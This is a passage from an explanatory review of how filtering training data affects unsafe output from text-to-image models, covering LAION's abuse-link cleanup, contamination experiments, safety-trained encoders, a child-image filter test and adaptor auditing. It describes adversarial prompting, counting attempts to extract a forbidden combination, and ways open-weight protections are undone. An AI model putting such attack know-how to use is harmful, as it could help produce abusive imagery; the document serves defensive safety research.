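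LAION (2024) solved the problem by deleting tens of millions of other links at the same time. On August 30, 2024, it released Re-LAION-5B in two versions. For both, it first compared the dataset with more than 16 million hashes from the Canadian Centre and Britain's Internet Watch Foundation, and with further hashes from Thiel. In 2023, LAION had computed exact hashes of the original images to detect whether anyone had replaced a linked picture, so it could find matches without opening any suspected link. It removed 2,236 matching links, including the 1,008 that Stanford had reported. It also removed links that Human Rights Watch had identified as leading to private information about children.

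LAION then applied the unsafe score. The "research" version leaves out images that scored above 0.95 and also triggered a keyword filter. The "research-safe" version leaves out every image that scored above 0.45, to remove most of the remaining sexual content. People who had kept the old dataset could clean their copies by comparing them with the new versions. The removed links included millions of harmless ones, which hid the illegal ones.

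| Filter | Images it flags or removes | Share of the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-5B's default, 2022 | *punsafe* above 0.5 | about 3% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 | *punsafe* cut-off of 0.1 | no figure published |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, final stage | *punsafe* cut-off of 0.98 | no figure published |
| Re-LAION-5B research | above 0.95, with suspicious keywords | 1.1% |
| Re-LAION-5B research-safe | above 0.45 | 3.0% |

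LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound on the links to suspected abuse material known to its partners, because many of the links were probably dead. The count can't show how much unknown or altered material the dataset linked to. Hash lists contain only images that someone has already identified, and LAION's exact hashes would miss a known image that a website had resized or saved again. LAION therefore goes too far in saying that the figure refutes claims of many thousands. The unsafe score wouldn't have been enough without the hashes either, since 92 of the samples for which Thiel gave LAION hashes scored below 0.95. LAION concluded that automatic filters alone can't guarantee that a web-scale dataset is free of such material, and advised other developers to obtain hash lists from expert organizations.

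### Public data and private data

LAION argues that open datasets are safer because anyone can inspect them and report faults. Its own history partly supports this. After outside researchers criticized its previous dataset, LAION-400M, LAION responded with better tags in LAION-5B. Thiel could do his study only because LAION had published the links. He told Hendrix that he suspected other image generators had the same problem to varying degrees, and he wanted developers to disclose more about their training data.

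The same openness let many developers build on the dataset before anyone had checked it properly. Stanford's findings came 21 months after the dataset's release, and by then people had copied the data, trained models on it and derived further models from those. LAION could withdraw the dataset but could not recall the copies or the models. Thiel told Hendrix at the end of December 2023 that he did not know of any site that had removed the affected models, although he thought most of the harm came from them. He favoured ending distribution of models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 that lacked additional safety measures. He also told Fortune that competition had led developers to rush many generative AI projects to market.

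Widely used open-weight image models now include Black Forest Labs' Flux, Alibaba's Qwen-Image and newer versions of Stable Diffusion, but much of the training data behind current models is proprietary. A developer can describe the kinds of images it intended to filter out, as Microsoft does for Lens, but outsiders need access to the data, or at least a list of its contents, to look for what the filters missed.

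Private data also makes it hard to explain changes in the models. Friedrich and colleagues gave the same set of prompts, most of them adversarial, to 17 open-weight models released between October 2022 and early 2026. The share of unsafe pictures rose by about six percentage points per year of release, with hate and self-harm increasing fastest. Weaker filtering could have contributed, but newer models may also follow prompts more accurately, including prompts for unsafe pictures.

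## How many unsafe training images does it take? A controlled experiment

Friedrich and colleagues isolated the effect of the training images by training the same text-to-image model on seven datasets that differed in size and in how many unsafe images they contained. They then gave each version the same 10,000 prompts. OpenAI also compared a filtered model with an unfiltered one but gave no rates, and Stability AI changed other things along with its filter.

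### One model, seven datasets

The model, PRX, has a 1.2-billion-parameter denoising network and a frozen T5-Gemma text encoder. Each version trained for 100,000 steps with the same settings, on 256 images per step. The images came from three public collections of pictures generated by other models, mainly Flux and Midjourney.

To find the unsafe images, the team used LlavaGuard (Helff, Friedrich and colleagues, 2024), a model that checks images against a written policy. Several team members had also worked on LlavaGuard. The policy has nine categories: hate, violence, sexual content, nudity, criminal planning, weapons or substance abuse, self-harm, animal cruelty, and disasters. LlavaGuard flagged 96,000 of the 7.94 million images.

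If a dataset has *N* images and the classifier flags *U* of them, the contamination rate is *p* = *U* / *N*. For the original collection, *p* is 1.2%. Adding unsafe images to a dataset raises both *p* and *U*, so a simple comparison can't show whether their share or their number matters.

The team therefore varied the two separately. One dataset was the original, and another left out all 96,000 flagged images. Two more included extra copies of flagged images, which raised *p* to 5% and 9.6%. Random samples of 1 million and 100,000 images kept *p* at the original 1.2%. The last dataset had only 1 million images, including all 96,000 flagged ones.

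Of the 10,000 test prompts, 1,000 were ordinary and 9,000 were adversarial, with 1,000 for each category. LlavaGuard also judged the pictures the models produced:

| Training images (*N*) | Flagged images (*U*) | Contamination (*p*) | Unsafe outputs, all prompts | Ordinary prompts | Adversarial prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.94 million | 0 | 0% | 16.6% | 1.2% | 18.3% |
| 7.94 million | 96,000 | 1.2% | 20.6% | 0.9% | 22.8% |
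| 8.24 million | 412,000 | 5.0% | 25.5% | 1.0% | 28.2% |
| 8.64 million | 829,000 | 9.6% | 26.4% | 0.5% | 29.2% |
| 1 million | 12,100 | 1.2% | 21.5% | 0.6% | 23.8% |
| 100,000 | 1,200 | 1.2% | 23.5% | 1.4% | 26.0% |
| 1 million | 96,000 | 9.6% | 26.2% | 1.5% | 29.0% |

Among the four large datasets, more contamination meant more unsafe outputs, but with diminishing returns. The first 1.2% of contamination added about 4 percentage points, while going from 5% to 9.6% added less than 1. Friedrich and colleagues summarize this with a saturating curve for the percentage of unsafe outputs:

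*q*(*p*) = 16.6 + 10.6 × *p*ⁿ / (1.2ⁿ + *p*ⁿ), with *n* = 1.16 and *p* in percent

According to this curve, the 1.2% in the original collection causes half of the possible increase, and the unsafe rate levels off at about 27%. But the curve has four parameters and the experiment tested only four values of *p*, so its shape between those values is largely a guess. The researchers also describe 20.6% unsafe outputs from 1.2% contamination as a 17-fold amplification, which is misleading because the model with no flagged training images already produced 16.6%.

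Three other classifiers scored the same pictures. The four classifiers' figures for the 0% model ranged from 9.2% to 19.3%, but all four ranked that model lowest, followed by the 1.2% and 5% models.

Chance also affects the results, since both training and generation start from random numbers. The team retrained the 0% and 1.2% models with other random seeds and generated new pictures. The average rates were 17.7% and 21.8%, so the gap of about 4 points held up. Individual results for the 0% model ranged from 11.4% to 20.1%, however, so a difference of 2 or 3 points between single runs may mean little. (The published table of these results has the same five numbers in its first row and first column, for both models, so it may contain a copying error.)

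### Share or number

The original dataset and the 1-million sample have the same contamination rate, but the original contains eight times as many unsafe images. The models trained on them have unsafe rates of 20.6% and 21.5%, a difference that chance could explain. The 100,000-image sample had the fewest unsafe images of the three, but its model had the highest unsafe rate, 23.5%. Friedrich and colleagues suspect that such a small dataset harms the model in general.

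The same 96,000 unsafe images led to 20.6% unsafe outputs when they were part of the large dataset and 26.2% when they were part of the small one. The small dataset's result was almost the same as that of the large dataset with 829,000 unsafe images, and both had a contamination rate of 9.6%.

With a fixed amount of training, the contamination rate also determines how often a model processes unsafe images. Every model processed 25.6 million images, counting repeats, in 100,000 steps of 256 images. At 1.2% contamination, about 310,000 of those were unsafe, whether the training set contained 96,000 different unsafe images used about three times each or 12,100 used about 26 times each. At 9.6%, about 2.5 million were unsafe.

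To separate these two effects, the team trained another model at 0.6% contamination for twice as long. Its unsafe rate was 18.4% after 100,000 steps and 18.8% after 200,000, when it had seen twice as many unsafe images. Doubling the contamination rate to 1.2% instead added 1.6 points. This suggests that the share of unsafe images matters more than the total number seen, but the evidence is thin. It comes from one training run and a sample of 4,000 prompts, and each rate has a margin of error of about one point either way.

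The share of unsafe images in a dataset seems to matter, rather than the number, which is mostly good news for developers whose datasets are growing. A filter with constant recall leaves more unsafe images in a larger dataset, but they make up about the same share of it.

### Ordinary prompts and image quality

For ordinary prompts, between 5 and 15 of each model's 1,000 pictures counted as unsafe, and the number was unrelated to contamination. Friedrich and colleagues attribute this rate of about 1% to classifier noise. The experiment found no sign of the unrequested violent or sexual pictures that OpenAI had worried about.

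The captions may be part of the reason. Most of the training images had detailed machine-written captions, so a violent picture probably had a caption that mentioned the violence. A model trained on such pairs learns to draw violence when a prompt asks for it. LAION's web captions were often vague, which makes it easier for a model to associate unsafe pictures with harmless words. A test of 1,000 prompts is also too small to reliably detect an increase from 1% to 1.3%, which would mean 3,000 more unsafe pictures for every million a service generates.

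Filtering did not measurably reduce image quality. The Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the overall statistics of generated and real images, was 28.1 for the fully filtered model and 27.9 for the unfiltered one (lower is better). Scores for how well pictures matched their prompts and how much people would like them also barely changed. But this filter removed only 1.2% of the data, and removing a much larger share can lower quality.

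These measures also miss some kinds of damage. Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, tested models that other researchers had altered for safety after training. One alteration improved FID from 17.2 to 16.2 but lowered the model's score from 76.3 to 71.6 on a test made up of specific questions about each picture, such as how many objects it shows and what colour they are. Nobody has reported such a test for the filtered PRX models. FID would probably also fail to detect a narrow loss like the missing guns in OpenAI's pictures of a military protest.

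### Why unsafe pictures remain at 0%

A model trained on no flagged images still produced unsafe pictures for 18.3% of the adversarial prompts. In the first version of their paper, in May 2026, Friedrich and colleagues attributed these mainly to the text encoder, which had learned from its own unfiltered web data. After further experiments, they concluded in a revised version that the more likely cause was the model combining elements of individually safe pictures. They inferred this by ruling out other explanations, so the conclusion depends on the strength of the evidence against those.

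Another possible explanation is that the filter missed unsafe images. To test this, the team built a stricter dataset using only images that all four classifiers labeled safe. This removed another 14.7% of the images, but the unsafe rate fell only from 16.6% to 13.6%. Between two smaller datasets of equal size, the difference was even smaller (13.8% with the stricter filter against 15.3%). Random variation between training runs could explain both differences.

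Friedrich and colleagues add that at least two of the other three classifiers flagged only 1.0% of the images in the supposedly clean dataset, which they consider far too few to explain the remainder. Their own main experiment weakens this argument, because 1.2% contamination added 4 points there. Missed images could therefore account for a few of the 16.6 points, perhaps the 3 that the stricter filter removed, but probably not for most of them.

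The four classifiers might also all miss the same kinds of unsafe image. *UnsafeBench* (2024), a test of older image classifiers, found that they often missed nudity and violence in AI-generated pictures with an artistic style, and all the training images here were AI-generated. But if LlavaGuard can't recognize a kind of unsafe image, it will also miss that kind in the model's output, so those images would not add to the measured unsafe rate. The team also trained a model on 1.5 million real photographs and other web images that LlavaGuard classified as safe. The classifiers agreed much more closely about these images, yet the model's unsafe rate was higher, at 23.1%. The new dataset also differed in size, subjects and captions, so the reason for the increase is unclear, but the result shows that unsafe output can persist after filtering even when the training data isn't AI-generated.

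The judge may also have been wrong about some of the output. In tests by Helff and colleagues, LlavaGuard caught 91% of unsafe images, and 88% of the images it flagged were unsafe. If the 88% figure held here, about 2 of the 16.6 points would be false alarms. The real number could be higher, because adversarial prompts probably produce many borderline pictures.

LlavaGuard probably also flags some pictures because they are badly drawn. After a quarter of its training, the 0% model had an unsafe rate of about 30%, which halved as training continued, although the model would hardly have known more about violence early in training than at the end. Some of the finished model's flagged pictures may be malformed too, but people would have to look at them to determine how many. Still, classifier error is unlikely to explain all of the remaining unsafe rate, because all four judges flagged at least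 9% of the cleanest model's pictures, while LlavaGuard flagged only about 1% of those from ordinary prompts.

The text encoder has some influence, since replacing it with a safety-trained one lowered the unsafe rate to 9.6%. But the encoder can only pass on a request for, say, a wound, and the denoising network must be able to generate one. The team also averaged the encodings of 400 unsafe and 400 safe prompts, took the difference between the two averages as an "unsafe direction", and removed it from every encoded prompt. The unsafe rate was 15.6% before and 16.8% after, a difference within the margin of error. This rules out only the simplest way an encoder could represent unsafe content.

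The remaining explanation is composition, which is quite plausible because LlavaGuard's policy deliberately allows many pictures of sensitive subjects. When Helff and colleagues applied LlavaGuard to ImageNet, a well-known collection of photographs, it placed about 36,000 pictures in the category for weapons and substance abuse but rated only 11,000 of them unsafe. A dataset with 0% contamination can therefore contain plenty of rifles, as well as people lying on the ground and red liquids. A model could easily combine these into a violent scene.

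The team generated 16 pictures for each of 256 test prompts with the 0% model. For 57% of the prompts, none of the pictures was unsafe; for 40%, some were; and for 2%, all were. This could happen if the model only sometimes combines the parts successfully, but also if the judge rates borderline pictures inconsistently. Composition probably explains a good deal of the remainder, though the experiment doesn't measure how much. A more direct test would remove one part from the training set and check whether the model can still draw the combination.

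### Safety-trained text encoders

The safety-trained encoder in the experiment was *Safe-CLIP* (2023). Its developers fine-tuned CLIP on pairs of safe and unsafe sentences generated by a language model, with matching generated images. They wanted to break the link between unsafe words or pictures and the regions of CLIP's internal representation that represent unsafe content. A denoising network that uses this encoder therefore gets a weaker signal that the user wants something unsafe.

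Friedrich and colleagues trained PRX from scratch with three different encoders:

| Text encoder | Unsafe outputs, 0% contamination | Unsafe outputs, 1.2% contamination |
|---|---|---|
| T5-Gemma | 16.6% | 20.6% |
| CLIP | 14.7% | 18.5% |
| Safe-CLIP | 9.6% | 13.0% |

Filtering the images lowered the unsafe rate by 3 to 4 percentage points with every encoder, so filtering and a safer encoder complement each other. But the choice of encoder had a larger effect. The model with Safe-CLIP and unfiltered images had a lower unsafe rate than the one with T5-Gemma and filtered images. The researchers emphasize that Safe-CLIP reduced the remaining unsafe rate by 42% compared with T5-Gemma. Ordinary CLIP is a fairer baseline because Safe-CLIP was made from it, and the reduction compared with ordinary CLIP is about a third.

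The standard quality measures were almost the same for CLIP and Safe-CLIP when the denoising network had trained with each encoder from the start. Yousaf and colleagues instead replaced the encoder of a finished model, putting Safe-CLIP into Stable Diffusion 1.4, which had been trained with the original CLIP. The share of attacks that produced nudity fell from 67.6% to 38.1%, but the score for following the details of a prompt fell from 76.3 to 60.1. *SafeR-CLIP* (2025), a successor meant to preserve more of CLIP's general knowledge, scored only slightly higher on the same measure in their test, at 60.7.

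Yousaf's team found that safety training had pushed the encodings of different prompts closer together, so the denoising network was less able to distinguish, for example, two dogs from three. They added a training penalty for pushing encodings together. The resulting encoder reduced successful attacks to 1.2% and kept the detail score at 75.4, although they trained and tested it only for sexual content.

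Newer models often use other encoders, such as T5. *TEA* (Farashah, Shi and colleagues, 2026) retrains an encoder on pairs of prompts such as "a topless woman in garden" and "a woman in summer dress in garden". It trains a second network to tell the two prompts apart by their encodings, and trains the encoder to prevent this. The training takes seconds, and the method also worked on Stable Diffusion 3.5, which uses T5. Because the method leaves the denoising network unchanged, anyone who downloads such a model can undo the protection by putting the original encoder back.

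### Nudity responds to filtering, hate and self-harm hardly do

Filtering reduced some kinds of unsafe output but not others. When the team removed the 1.2% of training images that had been flagged, the share of all outputs that LlavaGuard labelled as nudity fell from 4.5% to 2.7%. Hate went from 0.45% to 0.57% and self-harm from 0.18% to 0.23%. The weapons and substance abuse category made up 37.5% of the flagged images, but its share of outputs fell by only 0.8 percentage points.

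Friedrich and colleagues suggest that a model has to see nudity to draw it well, whereas hate and self-harm depend more on context. For example, a picture of someone being humiliated may contain only ordinary people, with the harm coming from how they are arranged. They recommend strict filtering for visually specific categories and other measures for the rest.

Another possible explanation is that the filter had very little self-harm content to remove, since only about 0.2% of the flagged images, or roughly 200 pictures, showed it. In the two datasets with extra copies, the team added equal numbers from each category, so the same few self-harm pictures appeared hundreds of times. Self-harm then rose to between 0.6% and 0.8% of the output, which suggests that training data does affect how often it appears when there are enough examples.

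LlavaGuard may also put self-harm pictures into other categories. In a sample of 609 unsafe pictures from a 0% model, 68 (11%) came from self-harm prompts, but LlavaGuard assigned only about 1% of that model's unsafe pictures to self-harm. *UnsafeBench* found that the classifiers it tested were weakest on hate, harassment and self-harm, so measurements of these categories should be trusted less than those of nudity.

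### Fine-tuning on safe pictures

Developers usually fine-tune their models before release, often on attractive pictures. The team did this with all seven models, using about 3,100 images that all four classifiers labeled safe, and the unsafe rate rose in every model. The cleanest model's rate rose by 8.7 points, from 16.6% to 25.3%, which is higher than the unfiltered model's rate before fine-tuning. The other large-dataset models rose by 4.4 to 6.0 points. Filtering still helped, but the gap between the cleanest and the most contaminated model shrank from 9.8 points to 6.9.

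The judge's reaction to damaged pictures is probably not the main cause this time. Excessive training could have damaged them, since the models went through the small dataset about 1,600 times. When the team repeated this on different hardware with the Safe-CLIP model, the pictures broke down into artifacts that LlavaGuard flagged. The team therefore ran a much shorter version, with 1,000 steps instead of 20,000, and the rate still rose by 8.7 points with T5-Gemma and 9.4 points with Safe-CLIP.

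*Safety Alignment Backfires* (2024) and *SPQR* (2025) also report that harmless fine-tuning can undo safety measures in image models, but in models that developers had first trained on unsafe material and then altered to suppress it. Fine-tuning may bring back what those models once learned, whereas the 0% model had not been trained on unsafe material. Friedrich and colleagues think that fine-tuning made it better at drawing realistic pictures in general, including unsafe ones. If so, a developer can't preserve the benefit of filtering just by keeping the fine-tuning data clean, and would have to measure the unsafe rate again after each round.

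### Larger models and the trend since 2022

The experiment used one family of models. A version with 3.6 billion parameters had nearly the same unsafe rates as the smaller one (16.3% at 0% contamination and 19.7% at 1.2%), but the researchers did not test other architectures or reinforcement learning, which some developers use after the main training. "Unsafe" means flagged by the classifiers, not necessarily illegal. The researchers did not train or test on illegal material such as child sexual abuse images, so the results are not direct evidence about it. Because nine in ten prompts were adversarial, overall rates such as 16.6% are far above what ordinary users would encounter.

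The same caution applies to the trend across the 17 open-weight models, in which the unsafe rate rose by about six points per year of release. Models varied a lot around this trend (the rank correlation between release date and unsafe rate was 0.58). Friedrich and colleagues warn that the increase doesn't necessarily mean developers have become less careful. Newer models draw more realistically, which by itself can raise the measured rate, as it may have done in the fine-tuning test. Developers also set different limits, so a company that focuses on preventing illegal content may do that well but still do badly on a test with nine broader categories. Friedrich works at Black Forest Labs, whose Flux models are among the 17, so he has some stake in how people read the trend.

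*FVH-Bench* (2026) provides separate evidence that capability matters. It tested 11 image generators on requests for pictures that could help someone cause harm, even if the pictures look innocuous. The generators rarely refused, and the more capable ones tended to produce more harmful results.

Better drawing can't fully explain this, because the rate for nudity stayed about the same over the years while the rates for hate and self-harm rose. Friedrich and colleagues think developers have filtered their training data for nudity and sexual content but paid less attention to the other categories. That would fit their finding that nudity responds well to filtering.

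## Removing one part of a forbidden combination: the child-image filter

LAION's clean-up deleted known abuse images, but a model can still combine what it learns from ordinary pictures of children with what it learns from adult pornography. The nonprofits Thorn, which builds technology against child sexual abuse, and All Tech Is Human therefore recommend also removing pictures of children from datasets that include adult sexual content. Many companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Google, have pledged to follow the groups' recommendations. Creţu and colleagues were the first to test whether this kind of filter works, in a study for the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy.

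### Choosing which part to remove

US law defines child sexual abuse material as a visual depiction of sexually explicit conduct involving a person under 18. A developer can prevent a model from combining children with sexual content by filtering either one out of the training data. Stability AI faced this choice in 2022 and removed pornography.

Removing all pictures of people would also work, as OpenAI's experience with GLIDE suggests, but few developers want an image generator that can't draw people. Creţu and colleagues chose to remove children because "under 18" is a narrower and clearer category than "sexually explicit conduct", which even specialists find hard to define. Their definition of a child includes paintings, sculptures and pictures that show only part of a body, since a model can also learn what children look like from a statue.

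The definition is clear, but a 17-year-old may look exactly like a 19-year-old in a photograph, so even a careful human labeller will make mistakes near the boundary.

### Finding the children

The team compared more than 20 automated ways of detecting children. Some estimated age from faces or bodies. Others asked an image-processing model a question about the picture. A third group used only the caption, either searching it for listed words or giving it to a language model. Word lists can flag unrelated captions. For example, a search for the letters "brat" will flag every caption that contains "celebration".

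For the benchmark, the researchers used two collections of web images with human labels. One was a sample of 10,000 pictures of people from CC3M, a dataset with fairly clean captions, and 1,675 of them showed a child. The other was a sample of 2,000 from LAION-Face, a collection of pictures in which software had detected a human face, and 237 of those showed a child. The best methods by recall were:

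| Dataset | Input | Method | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC3M | Caption | DeepSeek-V3 | 58.8% | 5.9% |
| CC3M | Image | LLaVA | 87.9% | 10.9% |
| CC3M | Both | LLaVA and a word list | 93.9% | 35.0% |
| LAION-Face | Caption | DeepSeek-V3 | 67.5% | 7.0% |
| LAION-Face | Image | Amazon Rekognition | 86.1% | 7.1% |
| LAION-Face | Both | Amazon Rekognition and DeepSeek-V3 | 92.4% | 13.3% |

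The combined methods flag a picture if either of their two parts does. This catches children that one part misses, but it also includes the false alarms from both. On CC3M, adding captions raised recall by 6 percentage points and more than tripled the false positive rate.

The researchers chose the method with 93.9% recall to filter the full CC3M dataset, of which they had downloaded 2,267,817 images. About 41.9% of the images show people, 16.9% of those show a child, and the filter misses 6.1% of the children:

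2,267,817 × 0.419 × 0.169 × 0.061 ≈ 9,800

About 9,800 pictures of children therefore remained. They made up about 0.6% of the filtered dataset, compared with 7.1% before filtering. The filter deleted 27.2% of all the images. By the same estimates, it removed about three pictures without a child for every picture with one.

The method with the highest recall would have taken an estimated 11,920 days to label all 34 million images in LAION-Face, because it depended on two commercial services that the team could not easily run in parallel. The team instead used the CC3M filter, which took nine days on eight high-end graphics processors. The filter's recall on LAION-Face was only 87.3%, so about 519,000 pictures of children remained, making up roughly 2% of the filtered data.

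A commercial developer has more computing power but also far more images to filter. If 7% of a two-billion-image dataset showed children, a filter with 93.9% recall would miss more than eight million of those images.

### Counting the attempts

Creţu and colleagues could not legally or ethically try to produce abuse images, so they tested a harmless combination instead, a child wearing glasses. Like the real target, it combines a child with a second concept that changes how the person looks. They trained text-to-image models from scratch on both datasets, with and without the filter, and recruited people online to judge the pictures.

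To measure difficulty, they borrowed an idea from cryptography, where researchers describe security as a game between an attacker and a defender. Here the attacker wins by getting the target picture out of the model. Let *r* be the chance that a single attempt succeeds. If attempts are independent, the chance that all *n* of them fail is (1 − *r*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ. The researchers define difficulty as the smallest *n* for which

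1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ ≥ 0.95

If half of all attempts succeed, *n* is 5. If one in a hundred succeeds, it is 299.

After filtering, 12 attempts were enough for the CC3M model and 9 for the LAION-Face model. A more systematic search for prompts reduced these figures to 9 and 7. A figure of 12 means that between 22% and 24% of single attempts succeeded.

The filter lowered the judges' average rating by more than two points on both datasets, on a scale from −3 (very confident that the picture doesn't show a child wearing glasses) to 3 (very confident that it does). But when the original success rate is high, even a large drop can add only a few attempts. For example, if a filter lowered *r* from 70% to 25%, *n* would rise from 3 to 11.

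A developer who wants real security needs a far lower success rate. Creţu and colleagues suggest requiring that an attacker need at least a long period, such as 20 years, to succeed. If each attempt takes five seconds, including the time to look at the result, 20 years allows about 126 million attempts. *r* would then have to be below about one in 42 million.

The researchers counted a judgement as a success if the person was at least slightly confident that the picture showed a child wearing glasses. A stricter threshold would have raised the number of attempts needed. The formula also uses an average over many prompts, some of which work much better than others, so someone who finds a good prompt may need fewer attempts than the formula gives.

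The researchers conclude that the filter gives limited protection to closed-weight models. Its protection did not survive later modification of open weights, and they found that even a perfect filter would have the same weakness.

For closed models, better detection might still make a difference. The team imitated a perfect filter by prompting Stable Diffusion 1.4 for a Pokémon character that first appeared after the model was trained. Neither the character's name nor any of 20 written descriptions produced it. This is encouraging, but a cartoon character with a particular design is probably easier to keep out of a model than childhood. Childhood has no sharp visual boundary with adulthood, so a model trained on images of young adults has already learned most of what it needs to draw a 17-year-old.

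Creţu and colleagues suggest finding out which pictures of children help a model learn to draw them. A distant figure on a beach may contribute very little. If so, a detector with imperfect recall could still be good enough, provided it caught the pictures that do help.

### Older children and missing playgrounds

Filtering raised the average apparent age of the children that the models drew from 7.6 to 15.0 years for the CC3M model and from 7.4 to 15.4 for the LAION-Face model. Adjusted for differences in style and quality, the increase was between six and eight years, depending on the dataset and the prompts.

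The filter therefore changed how the models depicted children. With few children left in the training data, the models probably relied more on pictures of young adults. An average apparent age of 15 suggests that many of the successes were pictures of older teenagers, whom judges can easily confuse with adults. The filter may have been considerably better at preventing pictures of young children than the figure of 12 attempts implies, but the researchers didn't publish counts by age. In law, a depiction of a 16-year-old is still a depiction of a child, although penalties in some US states are higher when the child is younger.

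Filtering also changed the pictures of things that often appear with children. The team gave the models three one-word prompts: "playground", "mother" and "woman".

Filtering made the LAION-Face model draw recognizable playgrounds less often but did not affect the CC3M model. LAION-Face contains only pictures with a visible face, and most of the faces at a playground belong to children, so the filter probably deleted most of its playground pictures. CC3M has many pictures without people, and these presumably included enough empty playgrounds for the model to learn from.

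The filtered models could still draw mothers and women, and sometimes drew mothers more reliably than before, perhaps because fewer of the remaining pictures also included a child. But the mothers looked older with both training datasets. The LAION-Face model also drew more of its women and mothers in a non-photographic style, such as painting. The researchers noticed more mothers with head coverings too, but did not measure this.

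A general measure of image quality, similar to FID, detected little of this. The change after filtering was statistically significant in only two comparisons. OpenAI noticed that guns were missing from its pictures of a military protest by looking at individual prompts, and a developer who filters out children would have to check individual prompts on related subjects.

To find out whether wrongly deleted pictures caused the changes, the team trained two more models using filters with much lower false positive rates. On LAION-Face, the mothers no longer looked significantly older and the women were no longer more stylized. On CC3M, however, the new filter caused problems that the old one had not, including fewer playgrounds. A more precise filter doesn't reliably prevent side effects. Some are unavoidable, because a child filter should remove pictures of mothers with their children, and the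 model learns what mothers look like partly from those pictures.

Creţu and colleagues expect a larger dataset to help with subjects that become hard to draw, since more pictures of each would remain after filtering. They don't expect it to correct changes in how the subjects look. If a filter removes pictures of younger mothers more often than pictures of older ones, the mothers in the remaining pictures will be too old on average, however many pictures there are.

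### How much a child wearing glasses can show

The experiment directly tested whether the filter stops models from drawing children. The models still drew children, so a developer can't assume that the filter has removed that part of the forbidden combination. This conclusion doesn't depend on how closely glasses resemble the real second concept.

The number of attempts does depend on using glasses as the stand-in. Glasses are a small addition to a face, and a model can learn to draw them from millions of pictures of adults. Abuse images are more complex. The test pictures showed faces and clothed people, so they don't test a model's ability to draw bodies or poses. Creţu and colleagues chose glasses because they expected the two combinations to behave similarly, but they acknowledge that they can't confirm this, so the figure of 12 is not an estimate for the illegal material.

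The stand-in may also make the test too easy because some of the 9,800 remaining pictures presumably show children who wear glasses, and the model could have learned the whole combination from those. A developer who also removed known abuse images would leave fewer examples of the real combination. The experiment can't show whether the models learned the combination from leftover examples or combined the two concepts themselves.

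Other differences suggest that the study may underestimate the problem. Its models were small and learned from at most 34 million images, while commercial models train on far larger datasets and combine concepts more skilfully. The researchers regard their CC3M results as an upper limit on the difficulty, partly because a larger dataset would contain more images of children that the filter missed. They cite the lower number of attempts for LAION-Face as support. But LAION-Face also had a larger share of children after filtering, about 2% compared with 0.6%, and Friedrich and colleagues found that the share of unsafe images matters more than their number, so the comparison can't show that size alone makes filtering less effective.

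The study also tested the child filter alone. A company that follows Thorn's principle might remove adult content as well, and a hosted service would check prompts and finished images. Such a service might block an account long before the twelfth attempt, although Creţu and colleagues warn that determined offenders can spread their attempts over several accounts.

The researchers also caution against using the number of attempts to declare a model safe. A low number shows that a defence has failed, but a high number shows only that the tested prompts work badly, and offenders may be willing to wait days for a result. Nobody can test every possible prompt, just as Friedrich's team could not rule out every cause of the unsafe pictures that remained at zero contamination.

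### Auditing a model without making pictures

Directly testing whether a model can produce child sexual abuse material is illegal in many places. Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluation without Generation* that in the United States even attempting to generate such material is unlawful, whatever the purpose. Their team, from MIT, Boston University and Thorn, developed a way to examine a model's internal computations without producing any images.

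The method is meant for websites that host models. Users of these sites upload adaptors, which are small files that specialize an existing model for a subject or style. Some offenders make adaptors for producing abuse images, and a site can't legally check a suspicious file by generating pictures with it. Checking by hand would also be slow, since one large site, Civitai, has reported hundreds of thousands of new adaptors in a single month. The US clearinghouse for reports of child exploitation received 4,700 reports of AI-generated abuse material in 2023 and 67,000 in 2024.

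The method, Gaussian probing, starts by combining the adaptor with the model it was made for. Instead of a prompt, the auditor gives the model random noise and runs the usual denoising steps. At each step, a program records the activations in one of the model's internal layers, which are the numbers that the layer passes on to the next. It then averages them over all the steps and over many different noise inputs. In the simplest version, the result for an adaptor Δ is

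Φ(Δ) = (1/*m*) Σⱼ (1/*T*) Σₜ *H*ₜ(Δ, *ν*ⱼ)

where *m* is the number of noise inputs, *T* is the number of denoising steps, *ν*ⱼ is one of the noise inputs and *H*ₜ is the set of activations at step *t*. The program never runs the decoder that would turn the result into a picture. A simple classifier, trained on adaptors whose purpose is known, then uses Φ to decide whether the new one is harmful.

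This can work because an adaptor changes the model's computations even without a prompt. Specializing a model for landscapes shifts its response to noise in a different direction than specializing it for pornography does. For small changes, the shift is approximately proportional to the change in the model's parameters, so a simple classifier may be enough to separate the two kinds of model.

Classifying the numbers in the adaptor file is a more obvious approach but may be less reliable, because those numbers also reflect the file's size and the settings its maker used in training. A classifier could learn to associate certain settings with harmful adaptors, and would then fail when the makers of those adaptors changed them. Simply rescaling the numbers might also fool it. Suriyakumar and colleagues report that Gaussian probing withstood this kind of manipulation.

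The researchers first tested the method on legal material, training 1,000 adaptors on ordinary pictures and 1,000 on adult pornography for each of three base models. They varied the training settings at random so that a classifier couldn't rely on them. In the hardest test, the classifier had to judge adaptors made from datasets that weren't represented in its training data. Gaussian probing did well, but on some base models a classifier that used a compressed version of the raw file did better. The researchers attribute this to traces of particular datasets in the files, which would be less useful for judging adaptors from unknown sources.

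They then tested adaptors from public websites and adaptors that offenders had made to produce abuse images, the latter through organizations with legal authority to hold them. They report that the method reliably detected both kinds of harmful adaptor. A hosting site would also need to know the false positive rate on its own uploads. With 200,000 new adaptors a month, even a 1% rate would mean up to 2,000 wrongly flagged files.

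Gaussian probing estimates whether someone trained an adaptor directly on forbidden material. It is not designed to detect a harmful ability that arises when a user combines several harmless adaptors, or when a general model combines concepts by itself, so a developer couldn't use it to check whether a child filter had worked. Training its classifier also requires examples of illegal adaptors, so most companies would have to rely on an authorized organization to do it.

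The test may also raise a legal problem, because the denoising steps produce a latent that a decoder could turn into a picture, even though the auditor never decodes it. Suriyakumar and colleagues treat this as a test without generation, and the risk seems small with random noise and no prompt. But some laws define images broadly. A new British rule on deleting intimate images, for example, covers stored data that someone could convert into a picture. An auditor would be wise to get legal advice first and to discard the latents immediately.

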